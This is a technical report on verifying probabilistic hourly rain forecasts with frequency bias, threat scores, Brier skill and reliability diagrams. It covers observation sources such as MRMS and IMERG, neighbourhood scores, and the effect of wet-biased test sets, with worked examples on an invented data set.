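# Verifying probabilistic hourly precipitation forecasts with the equitable threat score, frequency bias, Brier skill score and reliability diagrams

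## Hourly rain as a yes/no event, and the probabilities to be judged

Forecast verification compares past forecasts with what then happened. Weather services use it to track whether their forecasts are improving, and researchers use it to find faults in a forecasting system or to choose between two systems. The forecasts considered here give the probability that rain at a given place, in a given hour, exceeds a small amount such as 0.25 mm, and are issued from a few hours to about three days ahead. A single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to grade, because if a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Checking whether the percentages can be trusted requires a large set of forecasts and the matching observations.

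Forecasters commonly verify probabilistic hourly rain forecasts with the frequency bias, the equitable threat score, the Brier skill score and the reliability diagram. All four start from a yes/no question about each hour because of how hourly rain behaves.

### Why amounts make a poor target

Most hours are dry. Sun and Stein (2015, *A stochastic space-time model for intermittent precipitation occurrences*) counted rain in 6.47% of hours but 32.72% of days in three years of records from twelve rain gauges in Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina. At London's Heathrow airport, 91.27% of hourly totals between 1980 and 2012 were zero (*A Lévy-driven rainfall model with applications to futures pricing*, 2014). *How often does it really rain?* (2018) used hourly satellite estimates between 60°N and 60°S and found precipitation 11% of the time overall and about 8% over land.

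These shares depend heavily on the period and area over which rain is counted. In the satellite data, counting by days instead of hours raised the frequency by about 150%, and widening the grid cells from 0.25° to 1° raised it by 35%. So a base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurred, means little without a stated duration and area.

When rain does fall, most hourly totals are small and a few are very large. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, measured how far rainfall departs from a bell curve by estimating the power of the mean to which its variance is proportional. For a bell curve with constant spread, that power is 0. Data for Reading, Beijing and Kolkata, over periods from five minutes to a month, gave powers between about 1 and 2. Hunt objects to squared error for training machine-learning models, where it remains the default,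 but the same mismatch also makes it a poor way to judge forecasts.

Suppose, for example, that 5 mm of rain falls between four and five in the afternoon, but the forecast put it between two and three. The mean error over the afternoon is zero, which is a perfect score. The squared errors sum to 50, with 25 from the hour when rain was forecast but did not fall and 25 from the hour when it fell. For a forecast of no rain, they would sum to only 25. Correlation is little help either. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that it is sensitive to outliers and ignores bias, so a few downpours can dominate it and a forecast with twice the right amount everywhere can still score well. Errors in location cause the same problem as errors in timing. *Toward Improved Convection-Allowing Ensembles* (Schwartz, Kain and colleagues, 2010) points out that on a grid fine enough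 to produce individual showers, a small error in position can make a large difference at each grid point.

One alternative to scoring the amount is to ask only whether the hourly total exceeded a fixed threshold in millimetres, which defines the event. The usual threshold for "rain or no rain" comes from American practice. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the probability of precipitation as the chance of at least 0.01 inch at a given point over a specified period of 1 to 12 hours. One hundredth of an inch is 0.254 mm, which is also the amount that tipped the bucket once in the gauges of Sun and Stein. The percentage does not describe how much of the area will get wet, how much of the period will be rainy, or how hard the rain will fall. Because the period can vary, a 40% chance for one hour is a very different forecast from a 40% chance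 for twelve.

Treating hourly rain as a yes/no event discards information about the amount. An hour with 0.3 mm counts the same as an hour with 30 mm, and an hour of light drizzle that adds up to 0.2 mm counts as dry. People who care about heavy rain can set the threshold at 5 or 10 mm instead, but then they are studying a different and much rarer event.

### Three ways to get a probability

Weather models predict amounts of rain, which must be converted into probabilities. The simplest way is to use an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time, each with slightly different starting conditions or model physics. The probability at a grid point is the share of members whose rain exceeds the threshold there. If three members of ten do, the probability is 0.3. Ten members allow only eleven different values, so such an ensemble cannot produce a forecast of 1%. A worse problem is that the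 members can all be wrong in the same direction, and counting them does not remove this shared error. In the ten-member ensemble that Schwartz and colleagues studied over the central United States in spring 2007, every member produced too much rain on average at the afternoon peak.

With only one forecast to hand, the neighbourhood can stand in for the ensemble. A shower that the model puts 20 km away might well have landed here, so the share of nearby grid points above the threshold serves as the probability. Hamill (2026), in *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, used a version with weights that fade with distance:

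$$P(r)=\frac{\sum_{r'} B(r')\,e^{-|r-r'|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-|r-r'|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $B(r')$ is 1 at grid points $r'$ where the forecast rain reaches the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A small $\sigma$ keeps the detail but leaves most probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while a large $\sigma$ blurs the map. Hamill chose about 65 km for forecasts up to 12 hours ahead and about 108 km beyond 30 hours, because the position of the rain becomes less certain.

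Two kinds of neighbourhood probability are easy to confuse. Slides from UCAR, the American university consortium for atmospheric research, distinguish the probability of rain at a point, which uses the neighbours for smoothing, from the probability of rain anywhere within some distance of that point. If a forecast has rain at 45 of the 225 points in a square window, the unweighted smoothed probability is 0.20, but the forecast for rain anywhere in the window is yes. Each kind has to be verified against its own observations, and from here on this report uses only the probability at a point.

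The method also ignores how far the rain exceeds the threshold. In a storm on the coast of Washington State, Hamill's smoothed probabilities peaked offshore, although the model predicted lighter rain there than over the mountains.

A fitted distribution keeps that information. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, lists what such a distribution needs: it must never go below zero, it must allow exactly zero with some positive probability, and its positive part must lean towards small values with a long upper tail. Scheuerer met these demands by taking a skewed curve and moving everything below zero onto zero, with the ensemble setting the curve's position and width. Hamill handles the dry and wet parts separately. A number $p_0$ gives the probability of no rain at all. If there is rain, its amount follows a mixture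 of two Gamma distributions, which are flexible skewed curves for positive quantities, each with a shape $\alpha$ and a scale $\theta$. One curve represents lighter rain, with weight $w$, and the other heavier rain, with weight $1-w$. The probability that the amount $Y$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is then

$$P(Y>\tau)=(1-p_0)\big\{w\,[1-F(\tau;\alpha_1,\theta_1)]+(1-w)\,[1-F(\tau;\alpha_2,\theta_2)]\big\}$$

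where $F(\tau;\alpha,\theta)$ is the probability that a Gamma-distributed amount stays at or below $\tau$.

This example uses invented values: $p_0=0.6$, $w=0.7$, a light curve with shape 1 and scale 0.5 mm, and a heavy curve with shape 2 and scale 2 mm. The chance of any rain is 0.40. About 61% of the light curve and 99% of the heavy curve lie above 0.25 mm, so the chance of exceeding that threshold is 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.99), or about 0.29. The difference of 0.11 is the chance of rain too light to exceed the threshold. The chance of exceeding 5 mm is about 0.03. The probabilities for all thresholds come from the same distribution, so they can never be inconsistent, for instance by making 5 mm more likely to be exceeded than 0.25 mm.

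In Hamill's system, a neural network produces the six values in that formula, $p_0$, $w$, $\alpha_1$, $\theta_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\theta_2$, for every grid point and hour. Its inputs are the shape of the terrain, humidity from one weather model, and a single forecast of hourly rain from another, The Weather Company's global model GRAF, which has a grid spacing of about 4 km over the contiguous United States. Hamill trained the network against radar-based rain analyses, adjusting it to make the observed amounts as probable as possible under the predicted distributions. This kind of statistical correction, which uses past forecasts and observations to improve a model's output, is called postprocessing. The original version needed 192 networks, one for each combination of month and three-hour step out to 48 hours. Later in the year, *Methodological Changes to the Attention ResUNet Hourly Precipitation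 Postprocessor* (Hamill, 2026) replaced them with four, one per season, extended the forecasts to 72 hours, and added the local time of day and the usual monthly rainfall as inputs.

### An invented set of forecasts

Real systems issue millions of probabilities, so the table below uses a much smaller, invented set that can be followed by hand. The lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the hour it is for, is 12 hours. The table covers 10,000 point-hours (one place for one hour each), and the hourly total exceeded 0.25 mm in 500 of them, a base rate of 5%.

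| Forecast probability | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,500 | 85 |
| 0.10 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 350 | 105 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 |

In 350 point-hours, for example, the forecast probability was 0.30, and rain above the threshold followed in 105 of them.

Many decisions need a yes or no, so the user picks a probability, the cutoff, and treats every forecast at or above it as "yes". Writers on verification often call the cutoff a "threshold" too, which invites confusion with the rainfall threshold, the amount (such as 0.25 or 5 mm) that determines which hours count as rain. Raising the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.60 changes only which forecasts count as "yes".

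With a cutoff of 0.30, the bottom three rows of probabilities become 700 "yes" forecasts and the other 9,300 become "no". Setting them against the observations gives four counts, and the grid that holds them is the contingency table:

| | Rain above threshold | No rain above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | hits, a = 335 | false alarms, b = 365 |
| Forecast "no" | misses, c = 165 | correct negatives, d = 9,135 |

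The share of forecasts that were right is a poor summary for rare events, because it is dominated by correct negatives, most of which were easy to forecast. Someone who forecasts no rain in all 10,000 cases has 500 misses and 9,500 correct negatives, and is right 95% of the time. The forecasts in the table correctly predicted 335 of the 500 events, yet they were right in 9,470 cases overall, 30 fewer than forecasting no rain every time.

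The best cutoff depends on the user. Lowering it to 0.10 would add 80 hits but also 720 false alarms, which would be a bad trade for most users but worthwhile for someone to whom a missed event is very expensive.

### Calibration and discrimination

A contingency table records only which side of the cutoff each probability fell on, so forecasts of 0.31 and 0.99 both count as "yes". Judging the probabilities themselves requires assessing two properties, and forecasts can do well on one but poorly on the other.

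Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a forecast calibrated, or reliable, if the event occurs in 30% of the cases given a probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability the forecast gives. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases with rain than to the cases without. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so changing the probabilities without changing their order does not affect it.

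Halving every probability in the invented table makes the forecasts poorly calibrated without changing their discrimination. The 0.30 forecasts become 0.15 and the 0.90 forecasts become 0.45, so the probabilities no longer match how often rain follows. But the ranking of the 10,000 cases is the same as before, and a cutoff of 0.15 reproduces exactly the contingency table that 0.30 gave. Conversely, a forecaster who gives 0.05 every time is perfectly calibrated over these cases, since rain follows in 500 of 10,000, but has no discrimination.

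Calibration is the easier of the two to repair, because past results show how to relabel the probabilities, but relabelling has limits. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested a simple method of combining hourly forecasts that treated the hours as independent. When it gave a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm over six hours, at a 12-hour lead, that much fell only about 77% of the time. Relabelling could correct those forecasts to 77%, but it could not identify which of them should have stayed at 90%. A neural network that used information on how the hours were related issued 90% forecasts that came true about 90% of the time.

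Frequency bias and the equitable threat score use the contingency table and so depend on a cutoff, while the Brier skill score and the reliability diagram use the probabilities as issued. Frequency bias compares the number of "yes" forecasts with the number of observed events. The equitable threat score measures how well the "yes" forecasts coincided with the events, after a deduction for hits expected by chance. The Brier skill score measures how much closer the probabilities came to the outcomes than did climatology, the long-run frequency of the event for that place, season and hour. The reliability diagram shows whether rain occurred as often as each forecast probability implied.

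## Choosing the observations and matching them to the forecasts

All four measures treat the observation as the truth, so an error in the rain record counts against the forecast. Light hourly rain is especially sensitive to this, because many totals lie close to 0.25 mm and a small measuring error can move them across the threshold. Suppose that the record behind the invented data set missed one event in ten and wrongly showed an event in 1% of the other hours. It would contain 545 events instead of 500, and 95 of them would be false. A forecast that was right about all 10,000 hours would then have 50 false alarms and 95 misses. The 1% error rate produces more mismatches than the 10% rate because it applies to 9,500 hours instead of 500.

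### Gauges, radar and satellites

Rain gauges measure the precipitation that reaches the ground, but only through an opening of 80 to 325 square centimetres. Martinaitis, Osborne and colleagues (2020), in *A Physically Based Multisensor Quantitative Precipitation Estimation Approach for Gap-Filling Radar Coverage*, cite measurements from Florida showing a correlation of only about 0.30 between hourly totals from gauges 20 km apart, compared with 0.55 for daily totals. Wind also carries rain past the opening, and gauges blocked by snow or ice often report zero.

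Tipping-bucket gauges can record light rain in the wrong hour. If 0.1 mm falls in each of three hours, a bucket that tips at 0.254 mm tips once, in the third hour. The gauge then reports two dry hours and one event, although no hour reached the threshold. Rounding can also affect whether an event is counted. If the archive stores that tip as 0.25 mm, it counts as an event when the threshold is "at least 0.25 mm" but not when it is "more than 0.25 mm".

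Radar covers the ground between gauges but measures rain in the air, sometimes kilometres up. The American Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor system (MRMS), which Hamill used as the truth, corrects hourly radar estimates with gauge reports and puts them on a 1 km grid. According to *Multi-Sensor QPE*, a product guide from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, one version appears after about 20 minutes with 10% of the gauges, and another after about an hour with 60%. Because verification doesn't have to be immediate, it can use the later version.

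To remove false drizzle, the scheme that Martinaitis and colleagues describe resets hourly totals below 0.2 mm to zero. A threshold of 0.25 mm lies just above that limit. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 mm would give the same events as each other, so the product cannot verify forecasts of such small amounts. Stage IV, an older American analysis on a grid of about 4 km, also merges radar and gauges. Its long record makes it suitable for estimating climatology, and Hamill used it for this purpose.

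Satellites cover the oceans and the many countries without dense radar networks. NASA's IMERG combines microwave and infrared measurements into half-hourly estimates on a 0.1° grid, with cells about 10 km across. It stores rates to the nearest 0.01 mm per hour, but Huffman, Bolvin and colleagues (2024) state in *IMERG V07 Release Notes* that the real uncertainty is much larger. They advise users to check the estimates over snow, mountains and coasts.

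Xiong, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Continental evaluation of GPM IMERG V07B precipitation on a sub-daily scale*, compared IMERG with hourly gauges in the United States, western Europe and East Asia. The median bias in rain amount was only 7%, but IMERG showed rain too often and at too low an intensity, and it did poorly on drizzle. These errors do little harm to monthly totals, but they distort the verification of yes/no events because a good forecast would seem to predict rain too seldom. The errors also vary by region. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) compared IMERG with Stage IV and found IMERG wetter over the central and eastern United States and drier over the high ground of the West.

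For light hourly rain over the United States, MRMS is the best of these choices wherever the radar coverage is good. The choice is harder for Europe, where Hamill did not verify forecasts, partly for lack of a data set like MRMS. *PARDIG* (2026) used EURADCLIM, a gauge-adjusted radar record on a grid of about 2 km, but at the time it ran only to the end of 2023.

### Where the radar analysis is partly a forecast

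MRMS gives every grid cell a quality index between 0 and 1. In the version of Martinaitis and colleagues, the index is a number for blockage multiplied by a number for the height of the radar beam. The blockage number is 1 while terrain blocks less than a tenth of the beam, and falls in a straight line to 0 at 60%. The height number is 1 below 1,000 m above the ground. Above that, in rain below the freezing level, it is

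$$\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{h-1000}{4000}\right)^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the height of the top of the beam in metres. At 3,000 m this gives 0.78. With 20% of the beam blocked, the index is 0.8 × 0.78, or 0.62. A ridge that blocks half the beam brings it down to 0.16.

Where the index is low, MRMS blends in other data. In steep terrain it can use gauge reports interpolated using long-term rainfall maps. Elsewhere it uses one-hour forecasts from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an American weather model with a 3 km grid. On 43 days in the western United States, gauge-corrected radar alone gave on average 75% of the rain that independent volunteers measured, while the blend gave 97%. But where MRMS uses HRRR, the "observation" is partly another model's forecast. Hamill warns that the analyses in mountains may reflect HRRR's bias, and a forecast system with the same bias would score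 too well there.

Hamill therefore verified forecasts only where the index was at least 0.5, which removed many mountain points. For training, a minimum of 0.01 kept far more of the western United States but let in less trustworthy data. The published scores, including those for rough terrain, apply only to places with good radar coverage.

A minimum of 0.5 may still let some forecasts through. In the weighting that Martinaitis and colleagues published, radar gets full weight in warm, convective weather if the index is at least 0.3. When the freezing level is below 1,750 m, radar gets full weight only at an index of 1 and no weight at 0.6 or below. If the current system keeps those weights, a winter point with an index of 0.55 passes Hamill's test even though radar contributes nothing to its value. Repeating a winter verification with a stricter minimum would show whether this matters.

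### Points, boxes and hours

A forecast on a 4 km grid can refer to the rain at a point or to the average over a box of 16 square kilometres. These are different events with different base rates. Suppose the box is divided into 16 cells of one square kilometre. A light shower that drops 0.8 mm on each of four cells produces an event in those cells, but the box average is 0.2 mm, below the threshold. A downpour that drops 8 mm on a single cell produces an event only in that cell, but the box average of 0.5 mm makes the whole box an event. At a threshold of 5 mm, the downpour is an event for its cell but not for the box.

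Hamill took the 1 km MRMS value nearest to each point of the 4 km grid. This nearest-neighbour sampling keeps the base rate of the 1 km data. In Hamill's view, averaging would have removed the local variability that customers expect the probabilities to reflect. Averaging makes sense for a satellite product, and *GPROF-IR* (2026) averaged MRMS to a 0.1° grid to match IMERG.

Verifying against point values and verifying against box averages are both valid, but a forecast calibrated for points will look poorly calibrated against box averages. The same problem arises when a forecast for a grid box is compared with gauge readings. ECMWF, the European weather centre, cautions in its user guide that this mismatch lowers the equitable threat score. Scores against gauges are therefore not comparable with scores against a gridded analysis, even for the same forecasts.

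The forecast and observed hours also have to match. MRMS labels each hourly total with the time the hour ends, so pairing it with forecasts labelled by their start time misaligns the two by an hour. The observations can also contain position errors. Huffman and colleagues report that IMERG's gridding code had long placed some satellite inputs one grid box too far east.

### The double penalty

The mistimed afternoon rain in the earlier example had twice the squared error of a forecast of no rain, and yes/no counts also penalise such errors twice. A shower forecast 10 km too far east, or an hour too late, counts as both a false alarm and a miss, while a forecast with no shower counts only as a miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it favours smooth forecasts over detailed ones. Antonio (2026) shows in *Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error* that, if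 the mean is right, squared error is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation equals the observed standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between forecast and observations. At a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast has half the observed variability.

The penalty is fair for forecasts of the probability of rain at a point. Someone standing in the rain gains nothing from a correct forecast for a place 10 km away, and a forecaster who is unsure where the rain will fall should spread the probability over the area. The penalty is misleading when we want to judge whether a model produces realistic showers, or to compare a fine grid with a coarse one.

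Neighbourhood verification relaxes the demand for an exact match. The fractions skill score, its best-known form, compares the share of wet grid cells in a window around each point, $P_f$ in the forecast and $P_o$ in the observations:

$$\mathrm{FSS}=1-\frac{\langle (P_f-P_o)^2\rangle}{\langle P_f^2\rangle+\langle P_o^2\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all windows. If seven of 49 cells are wet in the forecast and a different seven are wet in the observations, there are no hits, but the two shares are equal, so the score for that window is 1.

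In *Assessing Hourly Precipitation Forecast Skill with the Fractions Skill Score*, Zhao and Zhang (2018) applied the fractions skill score to hourly forecasts for China in July and August 2016. For forecasts eight hours ahead and a threshold of 0.1 mm, the threat score averaged 0.18 and the fractions skill score, with a 170 km window, averaged 0.55. The two scores have different scales, so the difference between them does not measure skill that the threat score missed. The window needed to reach a fractions skill score of 0.5, which they took as the mark of a useful forecast, is more informative. It was about 130 km at 0.1 mm and more than 500 km at 5 mm.

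The fractions skill score can also favour forecasts that predict rain too often. Suppose the forecast and observed shares have a correlation of 0.5, and both have a standard deviation equal to the observed mean. By Antonio's formula, a forecast that predicts rain 30% too often then gets the best score, 0.77, which is only slightly better than the 0.75 for an unbiased forecast.

The size of the neighbourhood can determine which model scores better. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, compared HRRR with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind whose 0.25° grid is much coarser. They used 973 runs of each from January 2022 to August 2024 and six-hour totals from American weather stations. They treated the grid values in a window around each station as an ensemble and scored it with a measure of error across all amounts or across heavy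 amounts only.

With one grid value from each model, GraphCast scored better for heavy rain (above the 99th percentile for the station) at every lead time out to 48 hours. Loveday and Hertneky then used a block of 7 by 9 HRRR grid points, which covers about the same area as one GraphCast cell. With this block, HRRR scored better for heavy rain at short lead times but not at longer ones. When all amounts were weighted equally, results beyond 24 hours were mixed with one grid value, but HRRR scored better at every lead time with the larger block. Neighbourhood size mattered less for light rain. Six hours ahead, HRRR had lower Brier scores at thresholds below about 5 mm with every neighbourhood size.

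### Test sets with too much rain

Heavy rain is rare, so developers often build test sets with extra rainy cases. Choosing cases by what was observed changes the scores. If we keep all 500 events in the invented data set but only a random fifth of the other 9,500 hours, a cutoff of 0.30 still gives 335 hits and 165 misses, but false alarms drop from 365 to 73. Frequency bias falls from 1.40 to 0.82, so the forecasts seem to predict rain too seldom rather than too often. The threat score, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, rises from 0.39 to 0.58. Rain appears to follow 68% of the 30% forecasts.

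Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, found the same reversal in a real system. Their model uses satellite images to generate 20 possible radar maps of Germany for each of three times, up to 30 minutes ahead. They trained it once on a random sample of cases from 2015 to 2018 and once on an equally large sample in which wetter cases were more likely to be selected. They then tested both versions on two sets of 122,644 cases from 2020, one random and one rain-heavy. The table gives results for the version trained on rain-heavy data, with approximate rain rates converted from radar reflectivity.

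| Score | Random test set | Rain-heavy test set | Rain-heavy set, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 0.1 mm per hour | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Frequency bias, 2.6 mm per hour | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Threat score, 0.1 mm per hour | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The version trained on random cases showed the same reversal for light rain, from 1.38 to 0.59, so the test set was the cause. The choice of test set can therefore lead to a wrong correction. When Metzl and colleagues increased a setting that strengthens the influence of the satellite images, frequency bias for light rain improved from 0.69 to 0.94 on the rain-heavy set but worsened from 1.54 to 2.06 on the random set. The threat score rose on both sets, so it did not show that the bias had worsened on one of them.

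The last column of the table shows the remedy, which is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Metzl and colleagues could do this because they had recorded those chances. In the invented example, each remaining hour without an event counts five times. The method fails if the chances are unknown, or if some cases had no chance of selection, as in a collection of hand-picked storms. Rain-heavy data remain defensible for training, where they raised the threat score but made calibration modestly worse. The experiment covered one type of model and very short lead times, so the size of the training effect may differ elsewhere, but the arithmetic of the test set applies to any forecast.

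### Checks before scoring

- Score every system on the same places and hours. Loveday and Hertneky matched stations and times for each comparison and ignored GraphCast's forecasts beyond 48 hours, where the HRRR runs end.
- Keep missing observations separate from zeros, and look at when they occur. If gauges fail mostly in ice or violent storms, leaving those hours out is another way of selecting cases by the weather.
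- Use data that played no part in training or tuning. Loveday and Hertneky started in 2022 because GraphCast's developers had used data through 2021. Hamill chose the smoothing widths of the neighbourhood forecasts by their scores over 2025 and compared them with the neural network on months from the same year. That helped the neighbourhood forecasts, so it cannot explain the network's better results.
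- Report the number of days as well as the number of cases, because neighbouring points in the same storm are not independent.

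## How often the forecast says rain (frequency bias)

Frequency bias is the number of "yes" forecasts divided by the number of observed events:

$$\text{frequency bias}=\frac{a+b}{a+c}=1+\frac{b-c}{a+c}$$

A value above 1 means the forecasts predicted the event too often, and a value below 1 means they predicted it too seldom. The right-hand form shows that the bias exceeds 1 whenever false alarms (b) outnumber misses (c). Because the bias is a ratio, values of 2 and 0.5 are equally bad.

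For probabilities, the number of "yes" forecasts depends on the cutoff. In the invented data set, a cutoff of 0.10 gives 1,500 "yes" forecasts for 500 events, a bias of 3.0. Higher cutoffs give very different results:

| Cutoff | "Yes" forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 415 | 1,085 | 85 | 3.0 |
| 0.30 | 700 | 335 | 365 | 165 | 1.4 |
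| 0.60 | 350 | 230 | 120 | 270 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 380 | 0.30 |

Every row uses the same 10,000 probabilities, so the frequency bias depends on both the forecast and the cutoff. Hamill computes the counts at eleven cutoffs instead of one, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and plots the results on a diagram with lines of constant frequency bias.

Using the same cutoff for two systems doesn't make their biases comparable either. Halving every probability in the invented data cuts the number of "yes" forecasts at a cutoff of 0.30 from 700 to 350. Hamill notes that two sets of six-hourly forecasts produce different numbers of "yes" forecasts at the same cutoff because their calibration differs.

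The probabilities also have a bias, which can be measured without choosing a cutoff. They sum to 525 expected events, and 500 occurred. Their mean is 0.0525 against a base rate of 0.05, a ratio of 1.05. The whole excess comes from the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.90, which sum to 255 expected events where 230 occurred. Dividing every probability by 1.4 to correct the frequency bias of 1.4 would lower the mean to 0.0375, a quarter below the base rate.

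### Why a cutoff of 0.5 usually gives too few "yes" forecasts

A cutoff of 0.5, which means predicting rain whenever it is more likely than not, can give too few "yes" forecasts even when the probabilities are well calibrated. If the labels 0.60 and 0.90 in the invented data are changed to 0.55 and 0.80, every probability matches the observed frequency exactly, but the cutoff still gives 350 "yes" forecasts for 500 events, a bias of 0.70.

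The other 270 events fell in the 9,650 hours with a probability of 0.30 or less. "No" was the better forecast for each of those hours, but over so many hours the small chances of rain added up to 270 misses, compared with only 120 false alarms from the 350 "yes" forecasts. The shortage of "yes" forecasts therefore reflects how uncertain hourly rain is, and raising the probabilities to remove the shortage would make them too high.

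The calibrated forecaster who gives 0.05 every time cannot get a frequency bias of 1 at any cutoff. With a cutoff above 0.05, the forecaster never predicts rain, so the bias is 0. With a lower cutoff, the forecaster predicts rain every hour, and the bias is 20 because it rains in only 1 hour out of 20.

Calibrated forecasts can also produce too many "yes" forecasts at 0.5. If a calibrated system issued only 0 and 0.6, it would need 833 forecasts of 0.6 to account for 500 events, and its bias would be 1.67. Real hourly probabilities are rarely distributed this way, especially for heavier rain. At a threshold of 5 mm, Hamill left probabilities above 50% off the diagram because they were forecast too rarely to give stable results. The later version of the system was well calibrated 12 and 48 hours ahead, yet Hamill reports that each of its highest probabilities for 5 mm made up less than one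 forecast in a thousand.

### Raw model rain

A single model run predicts rainfall amounts, not probabilities, so its frequency bias needs no probability cutoff. *Definitions of Threat Score, Equitable Threat Score and Bias Score*, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), applies the same rainfall threshold to the forecast and observed amounts. The frequency bias then compares how often the model predicts at least that much rain with how often it falls.

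*PARDIG* includes hourly results for HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast model, and for ERA5, ECMWF's model-based reconstruction of past weather. The results cover 2016 to 2023 and use gauge-adjusted radar analyses as the truth. The HRES results use only the first six hours of each forecast. *PARDIG* reports the share of observed events that the model predicted, a/(a+c), and the share of its "yes" forecasts that were correct, a/(a+b). Dividing the first share by the second gives the approximate frequency biases below.

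| Threshold (mm in an hour) | HRES, United States | HRES, Europe | HRES, Japan | ERA5, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both models produce light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely. Part of this comes from comparing model grid boxes about 10 km across or larger with radar cells of 1 or 2 km, since averaging over a larger box spreads out light rain and lowers the peaks of heavy rain. But box size cannot explain all of the bias. On a 0.1° grid, HRES had at least 0.1 mm in an hour over 17% of the globe, compared with 10% for the final version of IMERG, which was close to unbiased against the same ground radars, with frequency biases of about 0.9 to 1.1 at 0.2 mm.

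The excess drizzle also lasts too long. *Sub-seasonal Modulation and Predictability of Indian monsoon hourly Rainfall Extremes* (2026) counted runs of consecutive hours with 0.1 to 1 mm of rain. Gauges in India rarely recorded runs longer than about 30 hours, but some runs in ERA5 lasted up to 200 hours. Frequency bias would reflect the extra wet hours but not the length of the runs.

Machine-learning models can have the same fault. In six-hourly forecasts for the Korean Peninsula, *Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning* (2026) found that GraphCast's frequency bias was about 1.5 at 1 mm, close to 1 at 10 mm, and below 1 at 20 mm. GraphCast was trained on reanalysis rain rather than direct observations, which may explain why its bias resembles that of ERA5.

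Finer grids help reduce the underforecasting of heavy rain. *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2025) found biases close to 1 for high-resolution models at a threshold of 25 mm in six hours, while global models predicted too few events. But high-resolution models can still produce too many storms. *HRRRCast* (2025) reports frequency biases from about 1.2 to more than 2.7 for the 3 km HRRR model, with the most overforecasting for weaker storms. Those figures are for radar echoes, so they don't measure the bias in hourly rainfall totals.

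### What averaging does to rain

An ensemble mean can have a poor frequency bias even if every member has a perfect one. Suppose ten members each forecast a 4 mm shower in a different one of ten grid cells, and 4 mm is observed in just one cell. Every member has a frequency bias of 1 at any threshold up to 4 mm. The mean has 0.4 mm in all ten cells, so its bias is 10 at a threshold of 0.25 mm and 0 at a threshold of 1 mm.

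*Radar Maxima* (2025) shows how much heavy rain averaging can remove. In a case from 2024, the mean of a German high-resolution ensemble peaked at 18.2 mm, while radar measured up to 92.3 mm per hour. The highest member value at each point reached up to 131 mm per hour, but using it spread heavy rain over areas where radar showed none. The share of members above 10 mm per hour peaked at 65%. That share is a probability, unlike the mean or the maximum, and a user can choose a cutoff for it.

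A single machine-learning forecast may already be an average. *RainFlow* (Meignin, Mallet and Viltard, 2026) explains that a model trained to minimise squared error learns the mean of the possible amounts, while one trained on absolute error learns the median. The paper estimates rain from satellite images, where many different rain fields can lie under the same clouds, but the argument also applies to forecasts. The median exceeds the rainfall threshold only where the chance of exceeding it is more than half, so using the median gives the same shortage of "yes" forecasts as a cutoff of 0.5.

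One remedy is the probability-matched mean, which ranks places by their ensemble-mean rainfall but takes the amounts from the individual members. In the ten-cell example, one cell would get 4 mm and the others nothing, which restores the frequency bias to 1, although the shower may still be in the wrong cell. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) used this method for very short-range forecasts because a plain average of 16 forecasts smoothed out heavy peaks that lay in slightly different places.

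### Choosing a cutoff to match the observed frequency

If the aim is to predict rain as often as it occurs, the cutoff can come from past forecasts:

1. Count the observed events in a set of past cases.
2. Sort the forecast probabilities for those cases from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list until the number of forecasts equals the number of events, and use the probability at that point as the cutoff.
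4. Check the frequency bias on other days.

The invented data contain 500 events, but 350 forecasts are at or above 0.60 and 700 are at or above 0.30, so no cutoff gives a bias of exactly 1. Probabilities in steps of 1% would separate the 350 forecasts now grouped at 0.30, and a cutoff that included the highest 150 of them would give a bias of 1.

Step 4 matters because the first three steps produce a bias near 1 on the original cases even if the cutoff works only for the weather in those cases. A system also needs a separate cutoff for each rainfall threshold, and usually for each lead time.

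*PARDIG* applies this idea to satellite-based rain estimates. It predicts a probability for each range of rain rates, then converts these into a single rate. A cutoff of 0.5 gave too little rain, so its developers chose lower cutoffs to match the frequencies measured by a radar in space. These were 0.32 to 0.34 for rates up to 4 mm per hour, 0.30 at 7 mm, 0.22 at 15 mm, and 0.16 at 25 mm and above.

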